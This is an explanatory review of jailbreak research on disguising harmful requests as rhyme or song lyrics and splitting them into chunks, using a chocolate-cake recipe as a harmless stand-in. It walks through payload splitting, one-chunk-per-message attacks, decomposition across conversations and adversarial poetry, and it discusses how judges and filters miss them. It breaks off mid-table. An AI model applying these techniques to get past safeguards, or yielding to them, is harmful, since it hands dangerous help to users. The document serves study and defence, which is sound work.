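# Jailbreaks that disguise a harmful request as song lyrics or split it into chunks

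## How models learn to refuse, and why rewording can defeat the training

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help that its safety training should make it refuse. The models here are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and write by predicting one piece of text after another. Many jailbreaks use argument or pretence, such as claiming to be a doctor or telling the model to play a villain. Others ask for the same thing in a different form. The user writes the request in rhyme or as song lyrics, or splits it into chunks that seem harmless one by one. Surprisingly, this can work even though the model has to understand the disguised request to answer it.

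As a harmless stand-in for the dangerous requests that researchers use, suppose a developer has decided that its model must never explain how to bake a chocolate cake. The model refuses when a user asks plainly. If the user then rewords the question and gets the recipe, they have jailbroken the model.

### Where refusals come from

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, when its developer trains it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. By the end, it can recite cake recipes, scan a sonnet, follow instructions in Italian and read several codes, but it has not yet learned to refuse requests.

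Models learn to refuse after pretraining. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers. They often go on to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimization, which also learns from human preferences (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025, *Guarding the Guardrails*). In RLHF, a separate reward model learns from people's preferences between answers, and the developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn a high reward (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*). If the raters preferred a polite refusal to a cake recipe, the model would learn to politely refuse questions about cake. Safety training is the part of this process that teaches the model to refuse.

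Some developers also train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of instructions so that, for example, an operator's ban on discussing cakes outranks a user's instruction to ignore it. Another method, deliberative alignment, trains the model to reason about whether a request is safe before it answers.

Shida and colleagues argue that safety training only makes refusal more probable. The model keeps its underlying ability to produce harmful answers, which can resurface when an input falls outside what the training covered. They apply this idea to safety by analogy with research on training models to reason, so it is an inference and not something they measured inside a model. It is consistent with the fact that jailbreaks can elicit such answers.

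Most products have a second line of defence in separate programs around the model, which Giarrusso and colleagues call guardrails. Many are classifiers, such as Llama Guard, that label text as safe or unsafe. An input filter reads the user's message before the model answers, while an exchange classifier reads the message and the answer together. A cake question in verse may slip past an input filter trained only on cake questions in prose, but if the model replies with an ordinary list of ingredients, the exchange classifier can check that plain text. So a success rate measured on a bare model is a poor guide to how often the same trick would get through a product with filters.

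### What counts as a success

Studies report an attack success rate, or ASR. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) uses the simplest definition, the number of jailbroken conversations divided by the total. The difficulty is deciding which conversations count as jailbroken. A judge has to label each response, and it may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model with written instructions.

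The same set of responses can yield different attack success rates (ASRs), depending on the judge. Suppose ten disguised requests for a cake recipe produce three refusals, two responses that repeat the question in other words, two cheerful verses about cake with no recipe in them, one list of ingredients without quantities or a baking time, and two usable recipes. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases counts seven successes, an ASR of 70%. A judge that accepts any real help counts three, or 30%, and one that requires a usable recipe counts two, or 20%.

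Gaps of this size turn up in real data. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six automated judges on human-labelled responses, including a set of 330 from which the compilers had already removed refusals. Human labellers marked 73 of those 330 (22%) as successful jailbreaks, whereas a judge that looked only for refusals would report a success rate near 100%. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) used two judges to score the same 12 million completions from one small model, and found a success rate per completion of 0.044 with one and 0.003 with the other.

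The most extreme case comes from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight attacks on three small open models. One attack translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases when judged by a list of refusal phrases, in 94 when judged by a trained classifier, and in 4 when judged by a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. These counts are not perfectly comparable, because each procedure also had its own way of choosing which of several responses to count. But the main fault is clear from the 50 responses that the classifier's procedure selected for one of the models. The researchers read them and found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

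Neither judge was consistently stricter in Nguyen and colleagues' data, so knowing which judges are strict can't correct for this. An attack that wraps the request in nested science fiction scored zero with the trained classifier and 56 out of 150 with the language-model judge, although the classifier was the more lenient of the two in the translation test. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a judge may react to the narrative form or foreign language of an answer in itself, so scores for answers written as songs may also be unreliable.

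A judge can even arrive at roughly the right total for the wrong reasons. On Mu's set of 330, the judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark had a precision of 64.7%, meaning that about a third of the responses it called successes were failures by the human labels. Yet it also missed some real successes, and the errors partly cancel: its reported figures work out at about 85 successes, against the 73 that people found. The best of the six judges, JADES, breaks the request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It wrongly flagged 3.9% of the failures in that set. (One of Mu's two datasets came from the team that built JADES, but this was the other one.)

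The number of tries also matters. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues point out that for p = 1% and 90 attempts, this is about 60%. They also sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2, 100 times each. For half of the requests, a language-model judge counted at least one response as a success. When they read the responses informally themselves, the figure was about 42%. So when an attack gets many tries, its success is evidence that the disguise works only if it beats the plain request given equally many tries.

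### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

The standard explanation of why safety training fails comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, July 2023), which proposed two causes. Later taxonomies have largely kept the paper's vocabulary.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" names competing objectives as one reason jailbreaks work. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims can conflict. The paper's main example is a request that tells the model to open its answer with a given cheerful phrase. The model complies because the instruction looks harmless and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. In the text from which the model learned language, a refusal almost never follows such an opening, so the most plausible continuation is the forbidden answer.

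Mismatched generalization is the other cause, and the more important one for disguises. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand harmful requests in forms it was never trained to refuse. Wei and colleagues' clearest example is a request written in a standard computer encoding, which looks like a random string of letters and digits. Large models had learned to read this encoding from pretraining data, but their safety training had probably never included examples of refusing such strings. The model therefore decodes the request and answers it without refusing.

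The researchers tested these ideas by using them to design attacks. They tried 30 methods, some new and some already popular online, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, all models from spring 2023 that have long since been superseded. The test set held 32 harmful requests from the two companies' own safety testing, so the models could be expected to refuse them. The researchers read and labelled each response by hand. They counted a response as a success if it did not refuse and was both harmful and on topic, and labelled it "unclear" if the model had misunderstood the request or drifted off topic. They did not grade quality, which makes this a fairly lenient judge in the sense of the cake example.

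Share of the 32 requests that got a harmful, on-topic answer:

| What the user did | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked plainly | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Demanded a cheerful opening phrase | 22% | 0% | 28% |
| Set rules on the wording of the answer | 22% | 25% | 69% |
| Encoded the request and asked for an encoded answer | 34% | 38% | 3% |
| Split the sensitive words into pieces | 34% | 59% | 9% |
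| Combined five tactics | 94% | 81% | 3% |
| Used whichever of 28 attacks worked | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The row for split words is the earliest result here that directly concerns chunking. GPT-4 picked out the sensitive phrases in each request, and the attack split only those, leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. It succeeded on 19 of 32 requests (59%) against Claude v1.3 and 11 (34%) against GPT-4. Claude v1.3 looks more exposed to this tactic, but the difference is eight requests, and a single request moves the figure by three points. Another 28% of GPT-4's responses and 16% of Claude's fell into the unclear class.

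Wei and colleagues then tested their three strongest attacks on a larger set of 317 requests that they had not looked at while designing the attacks. The best attack on each model succeeded on 93% of the requests for GPT-4 and 89% for Claude v1.3. All the very high success rates in the study came from combining tactics or from letting the attacker choose a method for each request. Shida and colleagues reported in 2026 that, in a small test, combining tactics also raised the success rate on a newer open model from OpenAI.

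The best evidence for the two causes comes from controlled changes. When Wei and colleagues replaced the cheerful opening with a neutral greeting, success on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. When they turned a list of rules against refusing into its opposite, success fell from 25% to zero. The attacks' success therefore depended on what the instructions said, as the competing-objectives explanation predicts. Evidence for mismatched generalization comes from Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained against harmful role play. One popular role-play prompt succeeded on 75% of the requests to GPT-4 and on none to Claude. Claude would not name the unicorn in a harmless control question when the same role play surrounded it. Yet encoded and split requests got through, so the training had covered role play but not these other disguises.

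The model's capability also matters. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3% of the encoded requests, and 91% of its responses were unclear, because it mostly could not read the encoding. GPT-4 could read it and was therefore vulnerable. Wei and colleagues explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's low rate of harmful answers to split-word requests in the same way, but that explanation is less certain. The model refused 53% of those requests, so in those cases it had apparently understood enough to decline, and it answered the harmless control question correctly under the same attack.

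Wei and colleagues concluded from this pattern that larger models will understand more kinds of input, and that each new ability could be used to disguise a harmful request unless safety training expands as fast. A filter weaker than the model it guards has the same problem, because it cannot flag harmful text in an encoding it cannot read. Their proposed remedy is safety-capability parity, which means safeguards as sophisticated as the model itself.

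The evidence for all of this is still indirect. OpenAI and Anthropic had not published their training data, so outsiders could not check whether encoded or split requests were missing from it, and the authors asked for replications on open models. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two causes a "prominent hypothesis" and said the reasons for such failures were insufficiently understood, an assessment that seems right.

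### Restyling, encoding and splitting

There are at least three different ways to make a harmful request not look like one, though people often lump them together. The cake example shows how they differ.

Restyling changes the form of a request. For example, the user asks for the recipe in four rhyming lines about a baker's daughter who has flour, cocoa and a hot oven and wants to know what comes next. Most of the words may differ from those in the plain request, but the text is still ordinary language, and any reader can tell that it asks for the recipe.

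Encoding keeps the question the same word for word but writes it in different symbols, much like a child's secret alphabet. A reader without the key can't tell what the question is about.

Splitting separates the parts of a request. In payload splitting, the model has to join the parts. For example, the two halves of the word "chocolate" might appear at opposite ends of the message. In decomposition, the user might ask separately about flour, cocoa and oven temperatures, then combine the answers into a recipe, so the model never sees the whole request.

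A crude filter that searches for the phrase "chocolate cake" catches the rhyme only if it keeps that phrase. The filter always misses the encoded question, and it misses the split one unless something first puts the pieces back in order.

Encoding is the clearest case of mismatched generalization, and Wei and colleagues (2023) put payload splitting in the same category. Giarrusso and colleagues agree that encodings are out-of-distribution inputs, but they classify split requests as "cognitive overload", on the idea that rejoining the fragments draws the model's attention away from its safety constraints. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations, though neither group ran it. If unfamiliarity is the problem, training on split requests should restore refusals, whereas if overload is the problem, a harder puzzle should still help the attacker even after the model has been trained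 on many like it.

Neither cause explains decomposition well. A model that explains what cocoa does in a batter has correctly answered an innocent question and had no reason to refuse. The problem is visible only when the questions are considered together.

Mismatched generalization is again the usual explanation for why restyling works. Giarrusso and colleagues put intent-preserving rewording in the same category as encodings. But the mismatch must be subtler for verse than for a cipher, because models routinely read and write poems. Safety training may not have covered the particular combination of a harmful request and a poetic form.

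Giarrusso and colleagues also report counts from a contest in which 48 students attacked a small Italian-English model. Conversations that used encoding or obfuscation succeeded in 13 of 139 cases (9.4%), those that used overload in 38 of 289 (13.1%), and direct requests with no technique in 7 of 110 (6.4%). The advantage of disguise was slight. But a model of that size may read disguised text badly, and most of the conversations mixed several techniques, so we can't tell from these figures which cause is responsible.

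### Three things a song can be

"A jailbreak with lyrics" can mean three different things. The request can be a song, as when the user sings the cake question. The answer can be a song, as when the user asks in plain prose for the recipe as a ballad with a chorus. Or the song can itself be the forbidden content, as when someone asks for the full words of a song under copyright or for a new anthem in praise of a massacre. This third kind of request hides nothing, and the model should refuse it because of the lyrics themselves, whatever form the request takes.

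A jailbreak can put the request in a song or demand a song as the answer, and the two probably exploit different weaknesses. A request written as lyrics is an example of mismatched generalization, while a demand for lyrics in reply looks more like competing objectives. Wei and colleagues found that rules on the style of an answer, such as a ban on long words, can make it hard for a model to produce its stock refusals, because developers tend to train those refusals in stiff, professional prose. A strict rhyme scheme would presumably have a similar effect, though they did not test one.

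Their experiment with encodings shows why disguising the request and disguising the answer need separate tests. On GPT-4, encoding only the request succeeded 9% of the time and asking only for an encoded answer succeeded 6% of the time, but doing both succeeded 34% of the time. On Claude v1.3, the figures were 0%, 3% and 38%. If song lyrics work at all like these encodings, a study that puts the request in lyrics and also asks for lyrics back cannot separate the two effects.

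The 2023 study includes a condition labelled "poems", with success rates of 12% on both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 and 16% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The prompt contained a harmful question in ordinary words, to be answered in prose, along with requests for several harmless poems, including a sonnet on rabbits and a limerick on cotton candy. The poems were a distraction, so these figures do not measure how well verse disguises a harmful request.

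## Splitting a request into chunks, 2023 to early 2025

### A trick from computer security

Payload splitting is older than chatbots. The payload of a malicious program is the part that does the damage. Attackers can get it past security software by breaking it into pieces that each look harmless, then having the target computer reassemble them. Kang, Li and colleagues (2023) applied the technique to language models in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, five months before Wei and colleagues published their results on split words.

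Kang and colleagues reasoned that a model which follows instructions well behaves much like an ordinary computer program. It can store text under a name, join pieces of text, carry out steps in order and choose between steps according to a condition. They compare these abilities to the "gadgets" of return-oriented programming, an attack that chains together snippets of code already in the computer's memory. Likewise, a user who wants the forbidden cake recipe doesn't have to teach the model to join the pieces of a question, because it already can.

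The researchers tried this on OpenAI's models, which then had three defences: a filter on the user's message, a filter on the answer, and training that made the model give useless replies to malicious requests. They wrote 25 scenarios, five each for hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing, scams and fake product promotion. They counted an attack as successful if none of the three defences reacted. Splitting succeeded in 92% of the scenarios where the plain request had failed.

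That percentage is based on only 12 scenarios, because plain requests already got through in 13 of the 25, including every scam and every product promotion. Splitting worked in 11 of the 12. The researchers also made up to nine attempts at writing each attack prompt, which may overstate the attack's advantage over a plain request. Splitting was the least successful of the three tactics they tried, since misspelled words and fictional scenarios both got through every time. OpenAI patched its defences against many of the specific prompts, but modified versions still worked when the paper came out.

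By the end of 2023 the tactic had several names. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts against three models. Entrants had to make a model print a fixed phrase or reveal a hidden key despite contrary instructions from the application using it, an attack security researchers call prompt injection. The organisers chose these goals partly to avoid eliciting anything truly harmful. Schulhoff and colleagues sorted the attacks into 29 techniques and found that "token smuggling" and "fragmentation concatenation" were other names for payload splitting, which they credit to Kang and colleagues.

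The contest is better evidence that people knew about splitting than that it worked well, because its success rates cover all the techniques together. Those rates were 7.7% for prompts in the practice area and 83.2% for prompts that entrants chose to submit. One challenge used chopping as a defence by putting a backslash before every character an entrant typed, which made the text very hard for the models of the time to understand or obey. Splitting can therefore hinder the attacker, as encoding did with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

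### Why a check on each chunk can miss the whole

An input filter might check messages one at a time and block any about chocolate cake. It would correctly pass the messages "choc", "olate ca" and "ke", because none of them is about anything on its own.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) defines a filter in terms of a set P of texts that the provider permits. The filter lets through any text in P and replaces any other text with a permissible one, such as a refusal. But two texts can both be in P even if joining them produces a text that is not, so a filter can judge every chunk correctly and still let the whole request through.

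One way to catch a split request is to rejoin the chunks before checking them. If they all arrive in one message, the filter has all the text it needs, but it must also work out how the pieces fit together. The instructions for joining them can be as complicated as a computer program, and Kang and colleagues point out that, in general, the only way to find out what a sufficiently complex program does is to run it. They conclude that what an input filter can catch is limited unless someone runs the model first.

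Glukhov and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. They concede that the theorem concerns machines with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers.

These are worst-case results, and the split requests of 2023 were far from the worst case. A filter as capable as the model, which Wei and colleagues recommended, could join two halves of a question as well as the model can. The practical difficulty is cost, because the provider has to run a second capable model on every message.

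*LLM Censorship* also has a theorem on the limits of checking the answer, which seems easier because the model has to write the recipe down at some point. The theorem assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation to its answer and that the user may know how to reverse it. A limerick about rabbits could then be the cake recipe in a code that only the user can read. More generally, some forbidden texts can be paired with an equal number of permitted ones. Swapping the texts in each pair is a reversible transformation, so each permitted text might be a forbidden one in disguise. If the filter has to block every text that might be a disguised recipe, it must block everything, and the only consistent alternative is to block nothing.

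The proof is sound, but its assumptions are strong. It covers a filter that checks only the output, whereas an exchange classifier also checks the user's instruction to disguise the answer. It also assumes that the model can reliably carry out any transformation, and Glukhov and colleagues note that models of the time often made mistakes. An arbitrary pairing is not much use to an attacker either, because a codebook that matches a particular limerick to a particular recipe already contains the recipe. A real user would need a general rule, which a defender may be able to recognise.

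Most splitting attacks don't disguise the answer this thoroughly anyway. They hide the question and then ask for a reply in ordinary prose.

### One chunk per message

*Jigsaw Puzzles* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) spreads the chunks over a conversation. The first message explains that a question will arrive in pieces, each of the next messages contains one piece, and the last message asks for the answer. A filter that checks each message separately never receives the whole question, but the model does because it processes the entire conversation so far.

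The October 2024 study used 189 harmful questions in seven categories, including fraud, malware and hate speech. The researchers tested five models that were current at the time, made five attempts at each question, and ran the experiment three times. They used Meta's Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. On average, 93.76% of the questions got a harmful answer. When the researchers asked the questions plainly, the figure ranged from 0.2% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 27% on Llama 3.1 70B.

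The 93.76% figure counts a question as a success if any of the five attempts worked. The average success rate per attempt across the five models was 77%. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate was 53% per attempt and 85% per question. If all the questions had been equally easy and the attempts independent, five tries at 53% would have succeeded on 98% of questions. The attack must therefore have worked on Gemini much more often for some questions than for others.

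A bigger problem for the headline figure is that the attack did more than split the question. Its opening message, a wrapper around the question, also told the model how to word its answer. These instructions resemble the demand for a cheerful opening phrase that Wei and colleagues had studied as a case of competing objectives. Yang and colleagues ran controls that help separate the two effects. One control used the wrapper but sent the question whole, and another split the question but removed most of the extra instructions.

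Share of attempts that the judge counted as successful:

| Model | Plain question | Wrapper, whole question | Split question, few extra instructions | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 38% | 2% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13% | 28% | 44% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1% | 92% | 21% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 7% | 50% | 67% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4% | 62% | 58% | 87% |

Splitting the question made almost no difference on GPT-4 Turbo. The wrapper succeeded 92% of the time with the question in one piece, so the attack's best result mainly shows the effect of the wrapper. Splitting mattered much more on GPT-4o, which nearly always refused the whole question, even inside the wrapper, but answered the split version two times in three. On Gemini, splitting achieved almost nothing without the extra instructions but raised the success rate by 15 points with them. An average over these five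 models hides that the attack worked for different reasons on different models.

In another comparison, all the chunks went into a single message. Success per attempt fell from 67% to 11% on GPT-4o and from 87% to 38% on GPT-4o mini. On Llama and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the five models tested, it changed by about three points at most. Yang and colleagues think chunks that arrive together tend to set off a model's safeguards. The GPT-4o results fit that explanation, but the Llama and GPT-4 Turbo results show that it doesn't hold for every model.

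The most informative control for designing a defence let the models write out the rejoined question before answering it. Success per attempt fell from 67% to 32% on GPT-4o and from 53% to 29% on Gemini. These two models seem to have been more likely to recognise the request as harmful when it was written out in full than when they had only the pieces. This supports mismatched generalization, at least for those two. The other three models changed by about three points or less, and GPT-4o mini became slightly more likely to give a harmful answer.

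Splitting a question too finely can make the attack less effective. With GPT-4o mini, finer splitting lowered the share of questions it answered harmfully from 98% to 96%, and in the failures the model had often put the pieces together wrongly and answered something else. When the researchers sent Gemini every word separately, the attack succeeded in 28% of attempts, compared with 38% when they sent the question in one piece. With so many pieces, models sometimes answered only part of the question or failed to join it at all. The attacker therefore wants chunks small enough to hide the request but large enough for the model to follow, and the right size depends on the model.

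Yang and colleagues also tested two defences, each a single sentence in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. The general sentence stated that the model was not easily persuaded and knew right from wrong, while the specific one stated that it still knew right from wrong when a question came in fractions. With 50 questions and 15 attempts at each, the attack succeeded on 92% of the questions with no defence, 84% with the general sentence and 76% with the specific one. The general sentence worked far better against an attack based on persuasion, reducing its success rate from 88% to 38%.

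The paper presents this as a sign that splitting is hard to defend against, but the target was GPT-4 Turbo, where a whole question in the wrapper had succeeded nearly as often as a split one. A warning about split questions could hardly have stopped an attack that barely relied on splitting. A test on GPT-4o would have been more interesting, but the researchers left it out because of the cost.

The judge, Llama Guard, agreed reasonably well with the researchers' labels on 500 responses. They labeled a response harmful only if both one of them and a second automated judge rated it harmful. On Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, Llama Guard scored 0.75 overall but only 0.55 for GPT-4o mini. That model sometimes answered only part of the question, and Llama Guard was more inclined to count such answers as successes, so the attack success rates for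 GPT-4o mini are probably a little too high.

### Harmless answers that add up

In every attack described so far, the model writes out the whole forbidden answer, so a check on the output could catch it. The user can avoid this by getting the answer in pieces and putting them together themselves.

*LLM Censorship* described the idea in July 2023 under the name Mosaic Prompts. A user who knows the structure of a forbidden text asks for its parts in separate conversations, and the model is allowed to provide each part. The paper's examples are malicious programs made from ordinary functions. A function that reads files or sends a message is harmless on its own, and programmers often ask for one. The user then has to combine the parts, and must either know how or learn it from the model.

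Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) tested this experimentally in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. The attacker has a small model of its own and access to a larger one with safeguards. The small model breaks the forbidden question into simpler ones and sends only those to the larger model, which never receives the original question. The small model records the useful part of each reply and can send further questions based on earlier replies. It then uses its records to answer the original question.

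An ordinary attack success rate is no use here, because every reply might be harmless. The researchers instead measured how much closer the attacker came to knowing the right answer. They took multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, and read off the probability that the small model gave to the correct option before and after the attack. If those probabilities are p₀ and p₁, the impermissible information leakage is

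p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

The logarithm measures how many times more confident the attacker has become. On its own, it would give the same score to a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% and a rise from 10% to 90%, although the first leaves the attacker almost as ignorant as before. Multiplying by p₁ corrects for this, so with natural logarithms the small rise scores 0.02 and the large one 1.98.

The researchers kept only questions that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe, and also used it to filter the larger model's inputs and outputs. They compared decomposition with PAIR, a jailbreak in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt until another complies. With Mistral 7B as the attacker's model, decomposition leaked an average of 0.95 on the biology questions, and PAIR leaked 0.43. For scale, an attacker who starts by guessing among four options and ends up 81% sure of the right one scores 0.95. On chemistry, the averages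 were 0.48 and 0.32, a difference that could easily be chance. With a small Llama model as the attacker, decomposition leaked at least twice as much as PAIR in both subjects, a statistically significant difference in each.

Decomposition also triggered fewer filter flags than PAIR. A decomposition attack typically took six exchanges and, depending on the subject and the attacker's model, raised an average of 0.03 to 0.34 flags. For PAIR, the range was 0.13 to 2.07.

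This comparison has limits. PAIR had to get a direct answer to a question that the filter was known to flag, and Glukhov and colleagues suspect that this held it back. Picking the right option in a test also falls far short of being able to do something dangerous. The baseline is a small model with no outside help, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain depended on having a capable chatbot. If the useful replies contained textbook facts, a search engine might have raised the score as much. The experiment does show that a filter that examines one exchange at a time can miss most of what an attacker learns.

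### Is decomposition a jailbreak?

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* argues that it isn't, because the attacker has a different goal. A "security adversary" wants a particular kind of forbidden output, and either gets it or doesn't. Jailbreakers, including those who use payload splitting, are security adversaries. An "inferential adversary" wants to know something, and can learn a little from each of many acceptable outputs. In principle, a model could refuse every forbidden request and an inferential adversary could still learn what they wanted to know.

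The paper draws a helpful comparison with privacy. Data holders used to think they could safely publish medical or financial records once they had removed the names. But a few ordinary details could together identify one person, even if none could alone. The solution in that field, differential privacy, limits how much anyone can learn about a person from the published results, whatever else they know.

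Glukhov and colleagues propose a limit of the same kind for chatbots, and show that it would make them much less useful. In their simplest scheme, the provider sets a maximum leak ε for each reply. If the worst possible question would leak L on average, the model answers with probability ε/L (or always, if L is below the limit) and otherwise returns a blank. If L is 0.5 and the limit is 0.1, the model answers one question in five, so even someone asking how to bake a cake gets a blank four times out of five. Leaks also add up over a series of questions. To keep the total within 0.1 over ten questions, even in the simple case where the replies are independent, the provider would have to limit each reply to 0.01, and the model would answer only one question in fifty.

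Calculating L would require knowing what every possible attacker already believes, so nobody could run this scheme on a real product as it stands. It is meant to prove that a trade-off exists. Facts about cocoa are useful to everyone who bakes, and a provider can't withhold them from one baker without knowing which baker is asking and why. The earlier paper therefore recommends treating this as a security problem, by controlling who has access and monitoring what they do.

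Glukhov and colleagues are right if each of the smaller questions is harmless, because the model then has nothing to refuse. In practice, some may be harmful.

### Decomposition for ordinary users

*Speak Easy* (Chan, Ri and colleagues, February 2025) looked at what someone without technical skill could do. Its method splits a harmful request into three smaller questions and asks each in six languages, including English and Zulu. It then translates the answers back into English, picks the best answer to each question, and combines the three. The researchers automated the process, but a patient person could do it by hand.

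On GPT-4o, the average success rate over four sets of harmful requests rose from 9% for direct requests to 56%. On two open models, Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, it rose by 30 and 23 percentage points.

These figures don't measure decomposition alone, because using several languages is also a jailbreak tactic. Further tests on GPT-4o, with 200 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, separate the two. The success rate was 11.5% with six languages but no splitting, 43% with three questions in English only, and 56% with three questions in six languages. Decomposition therefore contributed more than the use of several languages. The gain didn't come just from extra attempts, because the unsplit request also got six. GPT-4o refused 81% of the unsplit requests, but after splitting, it refused one or more of the three questions in only 1.5% of cases.

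Chan and colleagues also asked whether the answers would help someone who wanted to do harm, a question most jailbreak studies leave open. They had GPT-4 write 16 versions of each of ten harmful answers, one for each combination of four qualities being present or absent. Twenty people then rated how harmful the versions were. Informativeness (relevant, meaningful detail) affected the ratings most, followed by actionability (clear steps a person could follow). Coherence and brevity hardly mattered.

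The resulting measure, HarmScore, is zero if the model refuses. Otherwise it is the square root of the product of actionability and informativeness, each on a scale from 0 to 1, so an answer that has only one of the two scores low. An essay on the history of chocolate cake might score 0.9 for informativeness and 0.1 for actionability, which gives 0.3, whereas a simple average would give 0.5. GPT-4o's average HarmScore rose from 0.18 for direct requests to 0.76 with the full method.

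HarmScore improves on counting non-refusals, but it has three weaknesses. It doesn't check whether an answer is correct, so a detailed recipe that doesn't work could score very well. It weights the two qualities equally, although informativeness influenced the ratings about four times as much as the other quality. And the attack selects its answers with models trained for the same two qualities, which is bound to raise its score. This last effect seems small, since choosing answers at random still gave 0.72 on HarmBench, against 0.78 with selection.

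The researchers also checked HarmScore against the judgements of 27 graduate students, who labelled 360 responses. Its correlation with their labels was 0.73. An ordinary judge based on GPT-4o did just as well, and the standard HarmBench classifier reached 0.64. HarmScore was strongest on chemical questions and weakest on misinformation, where the harm lies in the text itself and there are no steps to follow.

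*Speak Easy* provides partial evidence that harmless answers can add up to a harmful one. The answers to the smaller questions scored low on actionability, and Chan and colleagues suggest that many become usable only in combination. But in the paper's worked example, which concerns a highly toxic compound, the first question is about source materials and a later one is about how to make the compound from them. The later question is harmful by itself, so a model that answers it has simply failed to refuse a harmful request.

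The method also has the target model do the splitting, so the first message to that model contains the whole harmful request. That message would give a filter as much information as a plain request. An attacker who plans the questions alone, or with a small model as in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, doesn't send the provider the whole request.

### Who puts the chunks back together

The models tested in these studies all have successors now, so the scores are out of date. The differences between the methods matter more because they determine which safeguard could work. The table also includes two ways of combining chunks with lyrics.

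| Method | What the user splits | Who reassembles it, and when | Is any single answer harmful? | Which check could see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payload splitting in one message (Kang and colleagues) | The text of the request | The model, before it answers | Yes | An input filter able to rejoin the chunks, or any check on the answer |
| Splitting across messages (Yang and colleagues) | The text of the request | The model, after the last chunk | Yes, the final one | A filter that reads all the messages together, or any check on the answer |
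| Decomposition (Glukhov and colleagues, Chan and colleagues) | The task, into separate questions | The user, after the answers arrive | Not if every question is innocent | A monitor that connects the questions, over a whole conversation or several |
| Lyrics with a piece of the request in each verse | The text of the request | The model, before it answers | Yes | The same checks as for payload splitting, if they can also read verse |
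| Separate requests for the verses of a harmful song | The song | The user, after the answers arrive | Perhaps not | A monitor that connects the verses |

Chunked lyrics can therefore belong to either family. If a user hides pieces of the cake question in four verses and asks for a plain answer, the model has to find the pieces, and an exchange classifier can still recognise the recipe when it appears. If the user asks for a song one verse at a time, with the flour in the first verse and the oven in the last, no single verse has to look like a recipe. The same is true when someone collects the words of a copyrighted song one line at a time.

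None of these studies tested verse. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that adding it could help or hurt the attack. Verse might hide the chunks better, but it would also make them harder for the model to interpret, and models in that study already lost track when they had too many chunks to join.

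## Requests written as verse or song, from late 2025

A poem can disguise a harmful request by changing almost every word of it, without dividing it into parts as the splitting studies did. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested this on 25 models from nine companies and reported that a single message in verse was often enough to jailbreak a model. Most of the researchers work at Icaro Lab, which is connected with the Italian company DexAI and Sapienza University of Rome. The abstract gives a 62% success rate and an eighteenfold increase over prose. The paper's tables support the 62% figure as an average over 20 poems, but the eighteenfold increase for only one of the 25 models.

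### Twenty poems and 1,200 conversions

The researchers wrote the 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian. The poems cover four areas: cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons capable of mass harm, and AI systems escaping human control. Each one sets a short scene in metaphor and ends with a single explicit instruction. The researchers kept the real poems private but printed a harmless imitation, which describes a baker with a secret oven and ends with a request for the method of making a layered cake.

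The researchers also took 1,200 harmful prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, with 100 prompts in each of 12 categories such as hate, privacy and violent crime. DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, rewrote them all as English verse, using five of the handmade poems as style examples. Every model then received each prompt once in prose and once in verse. This pairing makes the converted prompts more informative than the handmade poems. Each version got only one try, so repeated attempts can't have inflated the success rates.

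Three open models classified each response as safe or unsafe, and the majority label stood unless a person overruled it. Five people also supplied 2,100 labels for 600 of the roughly 60,000 responses.

The models were all current in late 2025. These are the results for nine of them, as the share of prompts that got an unsafe response:

| Model | 20 handmade poems | 1,200 prompts in prose | The same prompts in verse |
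|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat V3.1 | 95% | 8.8% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 10.2% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3 Max | 90% | 2.9% | 55.4% |
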